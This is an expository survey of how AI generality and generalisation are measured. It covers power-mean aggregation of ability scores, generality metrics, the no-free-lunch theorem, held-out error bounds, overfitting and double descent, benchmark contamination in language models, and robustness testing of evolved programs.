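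Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1, which is the lowest of the three when scores are uneven. As p falls further, M(p) approaches the lowest score in the profile. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from p = −1 to p = 1. The even system still scores 50%, because all these means are the same when the scores are equal, but the uneven one drops to about 12%.

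On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the current definition paper. The hypothetical system with amnesia and a score of 90% would get a little under 40% if its other nine scores were perfect.

Whether this is a better measure depends on how people use the system. If each job draws on a single ability, and all abilities come up equally often, the arithmetic mean gives the system's average performance across jobs. But many jobs need several abilities at once. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and failing at any of them may spoil the result. If a job has two independent steps that must both succeed, a system with success rates of 100% and 0% never finishes it, while one with 50% on each finishes it a quarter of the time. Fourati argues that human abilities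 depend on one another in this way. That is a reason to penalise gaps, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. The range from −1 to 1 is a compromise between means that Fourati considers too lenient and too strict.

A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The reported geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends heavily on this substitute, which works out at one millionth of a full score. A substitute of one hundredth would give almost 40%, and one trillionth would give about 4%. The average over all values of p is much less sensitive to the substitute, and would still be about 22% without one.

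How abilities are grouped matters more. If testers treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one domain, as earlier versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory did, GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40% would merge into 20%. With no zero left, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to over 50% without any change in what the model can do. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. When Fourati recalculates on-the-spot reasoning from its parts, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on whether the parts keep their weights. The variance of task scores also depends on the grouping.

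An even profile can also hide failures on easy tasks, because difficulty plays no part in Fourati's measure.

Fourati supports GPT-5's 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, but that score doesn't show whether the newer model still has a zero in one of the ten domains.

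### Generality in place of intelligence

Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They point out that the models with the best scores on ARC-AGI puzzles are often not the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is a good reason not to rely on puzzle scores when choosing a model for everyday use. But the paper does not test whether a generality score would predict people's preferences better.

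Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence testing. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well on many tasks, stability that a fixed set of tasks is enough to judge it by, and realism that a real inner capacity, intelligence, explains the results. They want to keep generality and drop the other two. They say that tasks make overlapping demands, so a system can do well on many of them without a single underlying capacity.

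The paper illustrates this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports, the second focuses on handball and badminton and then fails at polo, and the third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" that no finite description can capture. The paper concludes that only the first engineer, who pursues generality, succeeds. But that engineer also began with a fixed list of sports, which happened to include polo. The story gives no reason to expect any of the robots to manage water polo.

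The paper first defines generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from some probability distribution Q. This is an average, and the choice of Q plays the same role as the choice of tasks and weights in a benchmark. The paper later rejects averages because they don't distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. It then redefines generality as 1/spread, citing the 2021 metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

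The new spread has a different formula, however. It is a variance, which measures how far the difficulties of a system's successes lie from their own average:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

As before, ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. The 2021 formula compares a system with a perfect step that starts at zero, so its result depends on whether the successes are at the easy end. The variance measures only how close together the successes are. The table applies it to some invented systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

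| What the system solves | Average | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 1, nothing else | 10% | 0.29 | 3.46 |
| Everything from 0 to 5, nothing else | 50% | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| Everything from 5 to 10, nothing else | 50% | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 6.45 | 0.15 |
| Everything from 0 to 10 | 100% | 9.13 | 0.11 |

The system that solves only the easier half of the scale gets the same generality as the one that solves only the harder half. The paper gave a very similar pair as its example of why averages fail. The system that solves hardly anything ranks first and the one that solves everything ranks last. The 2021 formula gives both a spread of zero.

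Unreliable systems also get a higher 1/S. If the success rate at every difficulty falls from 100% to 1%, S² falls to a hundredth of its value and 1/S becomes ten times larger. Dividing the variance by the area under the curve would remove this fault, but not the other two. One of the paper's two measures can therefore rise while the other falls. If a system goes from solving everything up to difficulty 5 to solving everything up to difficulty 10, its expected performance doubles, while its 1/S falls by almost two thirds.

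The paper also offers a statistical argument for testing systems on many tasks. With n tasks and m cases of each, it says, the error in estimating average performance over the whole of Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). Its own derivation doesn't support this. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound it derives is

1/√m + 1/√n.

The 1/√m term comes from having a limited number of cases of each task, and the 1/√n term from having tried only some of the tasks. Suppose testers try 100 tasks with 10,000 cases each. The claimed rate gives 0.001, but the derived bound gives 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. If they use a million cases of each task, the claimed rate falls to 0.0001, but the bound stays above 0.1 because more cases of the same tasks don't remove the uncertainty about untried ones. A rate of 1/√(nm) can be right for average performance on the 100 tested tasks, but the paper claims it for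 all the tasks in Q. Its practical advice, to test on many tasks, still holds after the correction and is, if anything, more important.

### No free lunch

Some researchers doubt that a system can be general at all. A well-known argument for this view uses the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a program has learned the "yes" or "no" labels of some items and must predict the labels of two others. The two missing labels could turn out in four ways. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. If all four cases count equally, it averages one right out of two, the same as flipping coins. The theorem shows that, for any number of items, every learning method does equally well on items it has not seen when its results are averaged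 over all possible problems with equal weight.

A method that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others, so no method is best for everything. Sceptics conclude that what people call general is specialised in the problems people happen to meet.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that human intelligence is specialised. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer to every pattern. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each stores 32 bits, it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different states, so it could carry out practically none of those rules. LeCun also gives the example of shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same fixed way. The photographs contain as much information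 as before, but people can no longer recognise a face in them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called the brain general because, given enough time and memory, a system of that sort could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. The dispute is partly about words, since both agree that a brain can't carry out every possible rule.

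The more important objection is to giving all possible problems equal weight, since nearly all of them have no pattern to find. Of all the sequences of 100 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence, so the rest can hardly be described more briefly than by listing the answers. Failing to predict such sequences is no defect in a learner. If problems with patterns count for more, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula, the theorem no longer applies and some methods do better than others.

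Generality therefore always depends on how tasks are weighted. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten human abilities, and the no-free-lunch theorem weights all tasks equally, including those that are pure noise. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task, it ranks at least as high under any weighting. Chimpanzees are better climbers than humans, but humans still rank higher under any weighting that doesn't give most of the weight to a few such skills. Two language models, one better at mathematics and the other at following a film, are much harder to rank, because a modest change in the weights can reverse their order.

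## Generalisation as accuracy on data kept out of training

Every measure of breadth depends on someone's choice of tasks and weights. The standard account of generalisation in machine learning takes the weights from the data instead. It assumes that all cases come from a single source, and it weights each kind of case by how often that source produces it. If nine in ten of a hospital's X-rays show adults, X-rays of adults make up nine tenths of the score. The aim is to estimate how often a trained model will be wrong about new cases from the same source.

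### True error, training error and the gap

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the definitions with a market customer who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. The mangoes that the customer has already tried are the training data. A model h takes a mango's colour and softness, x, and returns a verdict, which is right if it matches the mango's actual quality, y. The true error of h is

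L(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y),

the probability that h is wrong about a mango drawn at random from the supply. Nobody can calculate it without trying every mango. The training error is the share of the training mangoes that h gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A model that is wrong about 2% of the training mangoes and 10% of the whole supply has a gap of 8 percentage points.

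A model can have a small gap between its training error and its true error and still be bad. If 40% of mangoes are bad, a model that labels every mango good has a true error of 40% and a training error close to that. Its gap is almost zero, but it can't tell good mangoes from bad ones. Statisticians call this underfitting.

### How far off a test score can be

Testers estimate the true error by counting mistakes on held-out data. Suppose that they fix the model first and then draw n test items at random from the source. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the test error misses the true error by more than t. In the two-sided form that Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, uses, it is

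P(|test error − true error| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With n = 1,000 and t = 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the right-hand side is about 0.013. The test error therefore has at most a 1.3% chance of being more than 5 points off. With n = 10,000 the exponent is −50, and the chance is negligible. Testers can also fix the confidence at 95% and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

This gives a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 items and 1.4 points for 10,000. So if a model gets 12% of 1,000 test items wrong, the 95% range for its true error is 7.7% to 16.3%.

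Halving the margin takes four times as many items. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that many popular test sets have about 10,000 items, yet thousands of papers a year present improvements of one point or less as progress. Such improvements can still be real. Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible true error rate, including 50%, where the measured error varies most by chance. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only about 0.4 points with 10,000 items.

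### Why the bound fails on the training data

The bound applies only if the model was chosen without using the items that test it, so it does not apply to the items the model was trained on. For example, suppose ten training items have yes-or-no labels set by coin flips, and a list of 1,024 models contains one for each possible pattern of ten answers. Any given model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, but a training procedure that picks the best model on the list will always find one that does. That model has a training error of zero and a true error of 50%, because nothing can predict new coin flips. Hoeffding's formula, if applied to the training items, would limit the chance of a gap this large to about 1.3%, but this procedure produces one every time.

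Requiring the bound to hold for every model on the list at once repairs it. With k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most k times the bound for a single model, so the 95% margin becomes √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n). With 10,000 training items, searching through a million models only roughly doubles the margin, from 1.4 points for a single model to 3.0.

Most families of models are infinite. Straight lines, for example, can have any slope. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis therefore measured how flexible a family is. Its VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. A straight line can separate three points on a plane in every way if they don't lie in a row, but it can't do this for any four points. The margin grows roughly with √(VC/n). The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable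 substitute for the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

### Overfitting ten noisy points

An example with numbers in place of yes-or-no labels shows what goes wrong when a family is too flexible. Ten measurements follow the rule y = x for the whole numbers x from 0 to 9, except that a separate coin flip for each one decides whether to add or subtract 1. One set of flips gives the values 1, 0, 1, 4, 5, 4, 7, 8, 7 and 8.

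The best-fitting straight line is y = 0.27 + 0.94x. It misses the ten measurements by about 1 on average, which is the size of the noise. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten adjustable coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all ten points. The table compares the line's and the polynomial's predictions between the measured points.

| x | True rule | Straight line | Degree-9 polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
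| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | −2.38 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.24 |
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.26 | 11.66 |

The polynomial has a training error of zero because it has fitted the coin flips as well as the rule. But near both ends it is about 3 units off, more than ten times as far off as the line, and at x = 10, one step beyond the data, it predicts −353. Programs that evolve by selection can overfit their test cases in the same way.

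### How to avoid overfitting

A simpler family can help, but a family can also be too simple, and in practice nobody knows the true rule. Researchers therefore fit several families to the training data, choose the one that does best on the validation set, and use the test set only to evaluate that choice. Schmidt points out that someone who tunes a model's settings on validation data loses the guarantee for those data, just as if the model had trained on them. *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that its experiments have no true test sets and that the accuracies it reports are validation accuracies.

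When data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, train on all but one and test on the part they left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the results. With the ten measurements and K = 10, the first round leaves out x = 0, where the measured value was 1. A line fitted to the other nine points predicts −0.1 there, while a polynomial that passes through all nine overfits and predicts −181.

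Another approach is to keep a flexible family and minimise the training error plus a penalty for complexity. In Vapnik's version, structural risk minimisation, the families form a sequence of increasing flexibility, and the penalty is the error margin for the simplest family that contains the model. The procedure chooses a more complicated model only if the improvement in fit outweighs the increase in the margin. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits polynomials with a penalty that is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers of x. On three problems, and for every amount of data Wilson tried, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did at least as well as both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15.

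Early stopping works on models that learn in many small steps, such as neural networks. Researchers check the error on held-out data during training and stop when it begins to rise, even if the training error is still falling.

More data also help, because the accidents average out. With 1,000 measurements instead of ten, a degree-9 polynomial could no longer pass through them all, and the best-fitting one would typically be within about 0.1 of the true rule.

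### What large networks changed

On this classical picture, a model that fits noisy training data perfectly has probably overfitted. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that this picture describes large neural networks poorly. The experimenters replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks, with unchanged training settings, learned the random labels perfectly but were wrong about 90% of the time on new photographs, as expected from guessing. Networks of the same kind trained on the true labels also reach a very low training error, but they do well on new photographs.

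The family of models is the same in both cases, so its flexibility can't explain the difference in the gap. Training might only ever reach a small part of the family, but Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that this part must be flexible enough to fit random labels, so it isn't simple in the classical sense. Switching off the usual penalties didn't remove the puzzle either, since the networks then did only slightly worse on new photographs.

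A related puzzle is double descent. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues compared models of increasing flexibility. The error on new data first fell and then rose, as in the classical picture, and peaked around the point where the models were just flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The degree-9 polynomial is at this peak, because only one such polynomial passes through the ten measurements. More flexible models can fit the same points in infinitely many ways, so a smooth fit can be chosen. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the peak as "catastrophic" overfitting, in contrast to the benign overfitting of large networks.

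The second descent can also come with longer training, a finding that *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, is a more striking delay. Their small networks fitted the training data but performed poorly on held-out data for a long time, then abruptly began to perform well. Someone who stops training as soon as the held-out error rises or levels off may miss either effect.

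Those small networks trained on the same examples many times, but most language models see each text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that the definition of grokking therefore has to change for language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) based their definition on a model's exposure to the short phrases that make a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical. They found delayed generalisation in all five grammatical phenomena they report.

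Whether these results require a new theory is in dispute. Wilson argues that they don't, and reproduces benign overfitting and double descent in simple linear models. He relies on an older bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for errors between 0 and 1:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

P(h) is the weight assigned to each model before training. If a million models share the weight equally, the calculation is essentially the earlier one for a list of a million. Wilson gives more weight to models with short descriptions, about 2^(−K) for a description of K bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 24 points for a network that compresses to 8,000 bits and 74 points for one that needs 80,000. The number of parameters before compression doesn't affect the margin. Wilson cites a bound of this type that guaranteed an error of at most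 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. The length of a description depends on the encoding, and they know of no theorem that robustly connects such simplicity to good generalisation. Wilson's bound holds for any encoding fixed in advance, but it works because few models can have short descriptions, and it gives no reason to think that short descriptions are more likely to be true. It can give a useful guarantee for a trained network that turns out to compress well, but it doesn't explain why training on real data should produce such a network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

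### How researchers overfit a test set

A reused test set can become unreliable much faster when researchers choose models based on earlier test scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares two cases. If researchers choose k models without looking at the test data, the largest error in the models' scores on n test items grows like √(log(k)/n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the largest error can grow like √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, leaving out constants, the errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points.

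The second case requires no skill. A competitor can submit 1,000 random answer sheets for a yes-or-no test of 10,000 items, reverse the answers on every sheet that scores below 50%, and then combine the sheets by taking the majority answer to each item. The combined sheet will score about 60%, but the same method does no better than a coin flip on new items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) reports that unreliable leaderboards are common in machine-learning competitions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues devised a method for reusing a test set safely, but most public benchmarks just publish their items.

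Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much less reliable two benchmarks had become after years of reuse. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they collected 10,000 new test images, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to select those that showed a given kind of object. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10.

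Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues consider three causes: luck in drawing the new images, overuse of the old ones, and a difference between the two sources. Luck could account for about one point. If overuse were the main cause, later models, which had benefited from more rounds of tuning, should have shown smaller gains on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

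That leaves a difference in source, and Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often the workers had selected the images.

| Test set | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | – |
| New, closest match | 73% | −11.8 points |
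| New, at least 70% for each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| New, most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the images in the three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. But the workers' selections can't be the whole explanation, because the set whose selections best match the original's has the largest drop in accuracy. The study also doesn't rule out that overuse of the original test set inflated every model's score on it by the same amount.

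Recht and colleagues explain why the ranking survived by giving each image a difficulty and assuming that every model's success rate falls as difficulty rises. This amounts to an agent characteristic curve for each model. A test with harder images then lowers all the scores but preserves their order. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points out that image classifiers agree with each other far more than their accuracies alone would imply. This helps explain why reusing the test set did so little harm, because testing many similar models gives researchers fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck than testing as many unrelated ones.

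### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

Language models brought a more direct problem, because the test items themselves can end up in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of this in GSM8k, a public benchmark of school mathematics problems from 2021. They paid people to write a new test of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. It matches GSM8k in the estimated number of steps per solution and the size of the answers.

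The researchers also checked that the new problems weren't harder than the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication scored about the same on both tests.

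Some later models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly all versions in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems despite a 6-point drop, so its ability didn't come only from memorisation.

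### Leaked test items in 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. An item counted as leaked only if the complete question and the reference answer both matched the original.

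| Benchmark | Leaked in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Leaked in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 34.6% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% |

The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The lower figures aren't estimates of true accuracy, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. For example, ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100% to 3.7%, which doesn't show that it can solve only 3.7% of new programming problems. The test can also miss leaks, since a model may have seen an item without reproducing it word for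 word.

Leaks can affect later training too. Some benchmarks grade AI agents with hidden tests. One task was to write a piece in four-part harmony, and its instructions didn't specify how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving 63 tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden requirements in 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be guesses or mistakes.

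*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compared models' success rates on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. This is weaker evidence of overfitting, because some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder, as seems to have happened with the new ImageNet images.

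Searching a model's training data for matching text doesn't find every leaked test item. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased items escape such searches and still raise scores. It also describes a check that needs no access to the training data. The order of items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones was probably trained on the file. This check can't detect items that appeared separately in the training data.

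Controlled experiments confirm that leaking test items into the training data raises scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers did this deliberately. In one study, models gained more from memorised items if they were larger or had seen the items more often.

### Private and renewed test sets

One remedy is to keep the test items secret. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independent open-source models reached 95%. Secrecy is hard to maintain, because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions. It also prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes or analysing results item by item. Setting a release date in advance is a sensible compromise, because outsiders can study the items after they have served their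 purpose.

A secret test can still be overused. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that some large companies gamed public chatbot rankings by testing several variants of a model on them. If ten equally good variants each have a 50% chance of success on each of 1,000 independent items, the highest score will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average through luck alone.

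Another remedy is to use fresh items. Some benchmarks are programs that put new numbers into each problem every time, so no exact item appears twice. Zhang and colleagues object that such variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Other benchmarks collect new items that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on this second kind of benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

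Test writers can also give public tests some protection. They can include a unique string of characters so that model builders can filter out any page containing it, but this relies on the builders' cooperation. Test writers can also write questions with several acceptable answers and choose one at random as the official answer. A model that gives the official answer more often than expected by chance has probably seen the answer key.

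### What a held-out average leaves out

Even a new and secret test set measures only average accuracy over the source of its tasks. If the invented agents Low, Half and High had been trained, and each scored 50% on both its training tasks and new ones, all three would have a generalisation gap of zero, even though Low fails only on hard tasks and High only on easy ones.

A large test set may reveal little about accuracy at one level of difficulty. If 100 of 10,000 test items are hard, Hoeffding's bound gives a 95% margin of 1.4 points for the whole test but 13.6 points for the hard items alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that, on an ageing benchmark, much of the useful information comes from the few items that are still difficult and haven't leaked. The margin on those items is therefore often the one that matters. For a kind of task that the source never produces, n is 0 and the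 right-hand side of Hoeffding's formula is 2, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

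## How evolved programs and game players were tested for generality

Researchers in evolutionary computation often had no source of new cases for held-out testing. They scored their programs on a single puzzle, a few lists of numbers or whichever opponents were available, and then wanted to know what the best programs could do on other cases. They often used "generality" or "robustness" to mean what machine-learning researchers call generalisation. For game players, they also measured how results changed with the opponent's strength, which is much closer to generality in the difficulty-based sense.

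### How genetic programming works

Genetic programming uses variation and selection to write computer programs. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes the version Reynolds used in the early 1990s. The computer creates between 1,000 and 5,000 random programs and scores each one. To choose each of two parents, it draws seven programs at random and takes the best. It then replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of the other, sometimes changes an instruction at random, scores the new program and deletes an old one to make room. Programs with high scores have more offspring, so scores tend to rise over many thousands of steps.

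A program's score is usually an average over a set of test cases. In machine-learning terms these are training data, because they determine which programs survive. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) gives a toy task with four cases. The program must turn 3 and 3 into 0, 2 and 5 into 7, 8 and 1 into 9, and 6 and 6 into 0. A program that returns 0 for equal numbers and their sum for all others passes. If every case had contained two unequal numbers, plain addition would have scored just as well.

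### Programs that worked on a single case

The artificial ant is the standard example. It lives on a grid of 32 by 32 squares whose edges wrap around, with food along a broken path called the Santa Fe trail. The ant can sense food on the square ahead, step forward, or turn. An evolved program steers the ant and is scored by how much food the ant eats in a fixed number of steps. In the usual version, the ant always starts on the same square, facing the same way, on the same trail.

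Each program is therefore tested only on the Santa Fe trail. It gets full marks whether it collects the food by a method that would work on many trails, such as looking to both sides when the food runs out, or by a sequence of turns that happens to fit the gaps in this one. *Promoting Generalisation of Learned Behaviours in Genetic Programming* (1998) reports that solutions to the ant problem were brittle. This is unsurprising, since the score did not penalise programs for relying on the details of one trail.

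Kushchu (2002), in *Genetic programming and evolutionary generalization*, reviewed such failures and the proposed remedies. He distinguishes problems that come with a data set from those where feedback comes from an environment. Researchers can set aside part of a data set for testing, but for an environment like the ant's grid they have to build further cases. Kushchu did so by altering the food trail and creating new trails.

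Sorting is a stricter test, because a sorting program has to work on every list. Kinnear (1993) evolved programs that did, and most were about as simple as bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers. He scored each program by counting the pairs of numbers still in the wrong order when it stopped, and added penalties for long programs and for programs that left a list more disordered than before (O’Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos, 2014, *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*). Kinnear found that rewarding short programs also improved results on lists not used in the evolution. Another researcher reproduced his work in 2009.

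O'Neill and colleagues ran their own experiment with only five training lists, of 8 to 20 numbers each. With basic instructions, none of their runs produced a program that sorted all five. Once they added an instruction for swapping two numbers, all 100 runs that allowed one loop inside another succeeded. One of the successful programs takes each position i in turn, goes through every position j, and swaps the two numbers if the one at j is larger.

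This program sorts every list, though five lists would normally be weak evidence of that. The first pass of the outer loop puts the largest number first, and each later pass inserts one more number in its proper place among those before it. Evolved programs are sometimes short enough for a proof like this, which covers all lists, as no amount of held-out data can.

### Test cases that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which checks the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve the shortest network that sorts 16 numbers, and found that the search got stuck on networks that were good but not the best. He then let the test lists evolve too. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* describes such a system,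 in which a network's score rises with each list it sorts and a list's score rises with each network that fails to sort it.

For example, suppose a network for sorting three numbers only compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It sorts four of the six possible orders but fails on 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, because the smallest number starts last and can move only one place forward. On random lists it scores about 67%. If the test lists evolve, those two orders get the highest scores and replace the others, and the network's score drops to zero. A network that compares positions 1 and 2 again at the end sorts all six orders, so it keeps its full score.

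Reynolds writes that Hillis evolved his test cases "to force generality". The best sorting network Hillis found this way was only one comparison longer than the shortest then known. Sorting networks are also unusually easy to test completely, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of any numbers. A complete check for 16 positions therefore takes 65,536 lists instead of the roughly 21 trillion possible orders.

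Pagie and Mitchell note that evolving the test cases along with the programs, called co-evolution, outperforms ordinary evolution in some studies and leads the search astray in others. Panait and Luke compared co-evolution with the simpler remedies on four problems in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs* (2003). In the ant problem, the ant could now start on any square and face any direction, which gave 4,096 cases. In the second problem, the program had to recover a formula from points on its curve. The multiplexer problem required it to use three bits to select which of eight other bits to output, and the parity problem required it to determine whether the number of ones among four bits was even.

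Panait and Luke gave each method only a small share of the possible cases, such as 10 starting positions for the ant. One method used the same random cases throughout, while others drew new ones for each program or each generation. They also tried "sharing", which gives a program more credit for cases that few others handle well, with both random and co-evolved cases. They ran each method 50 times per problem, then tested the winners on new cases.

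| Problem | Best methods on new cases | Lowest-ranked method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | co-evolution, new cases each generation, sharing | co-evolution with sharing |
| Ant | co-evolution, with or without sharing | fixed cases |
| Multiplexer | new cases for each program, sharing | co-evolution |
| Parity | sharing, co-evolution with sharing | co-evolution |

Using fixed cases was never among the best methods. But if the cases change, two programs may face different ones, and the better program may get the lower score because its cases were harder.

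Plain co-evolution came first on two problems and last on the other two. Panait and Luke suspected that hard test cases are too easy to find in the multiplexer and parity problems, so the cases become so hard that every program fails and selection can't favour the better ones. They checked this on the parity problem by cutting the population of test sets to two and slowing their mutation, and the resulting programs did significantly better on new cases. This quick check covered only one problem, but it supports their explanation.

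Panait and Luke also found overfitting to the validation set. On the ant problem, the winners from three methods did significantly worse on the final test cases than on the validation cases used to select them.

Researchers have also added noise to what a program senses, so that it can't rely on exact values. Panait and Luke mention a suggestion from Reynolds's work on simulated vehicles in a corridor to score a program by the worst of several noisy runs. This favours reliability much more than an average does. A program that succeeds in 90% of runs gets through five runs without a failure only 59% of the time.

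### Shorter programs and new cases

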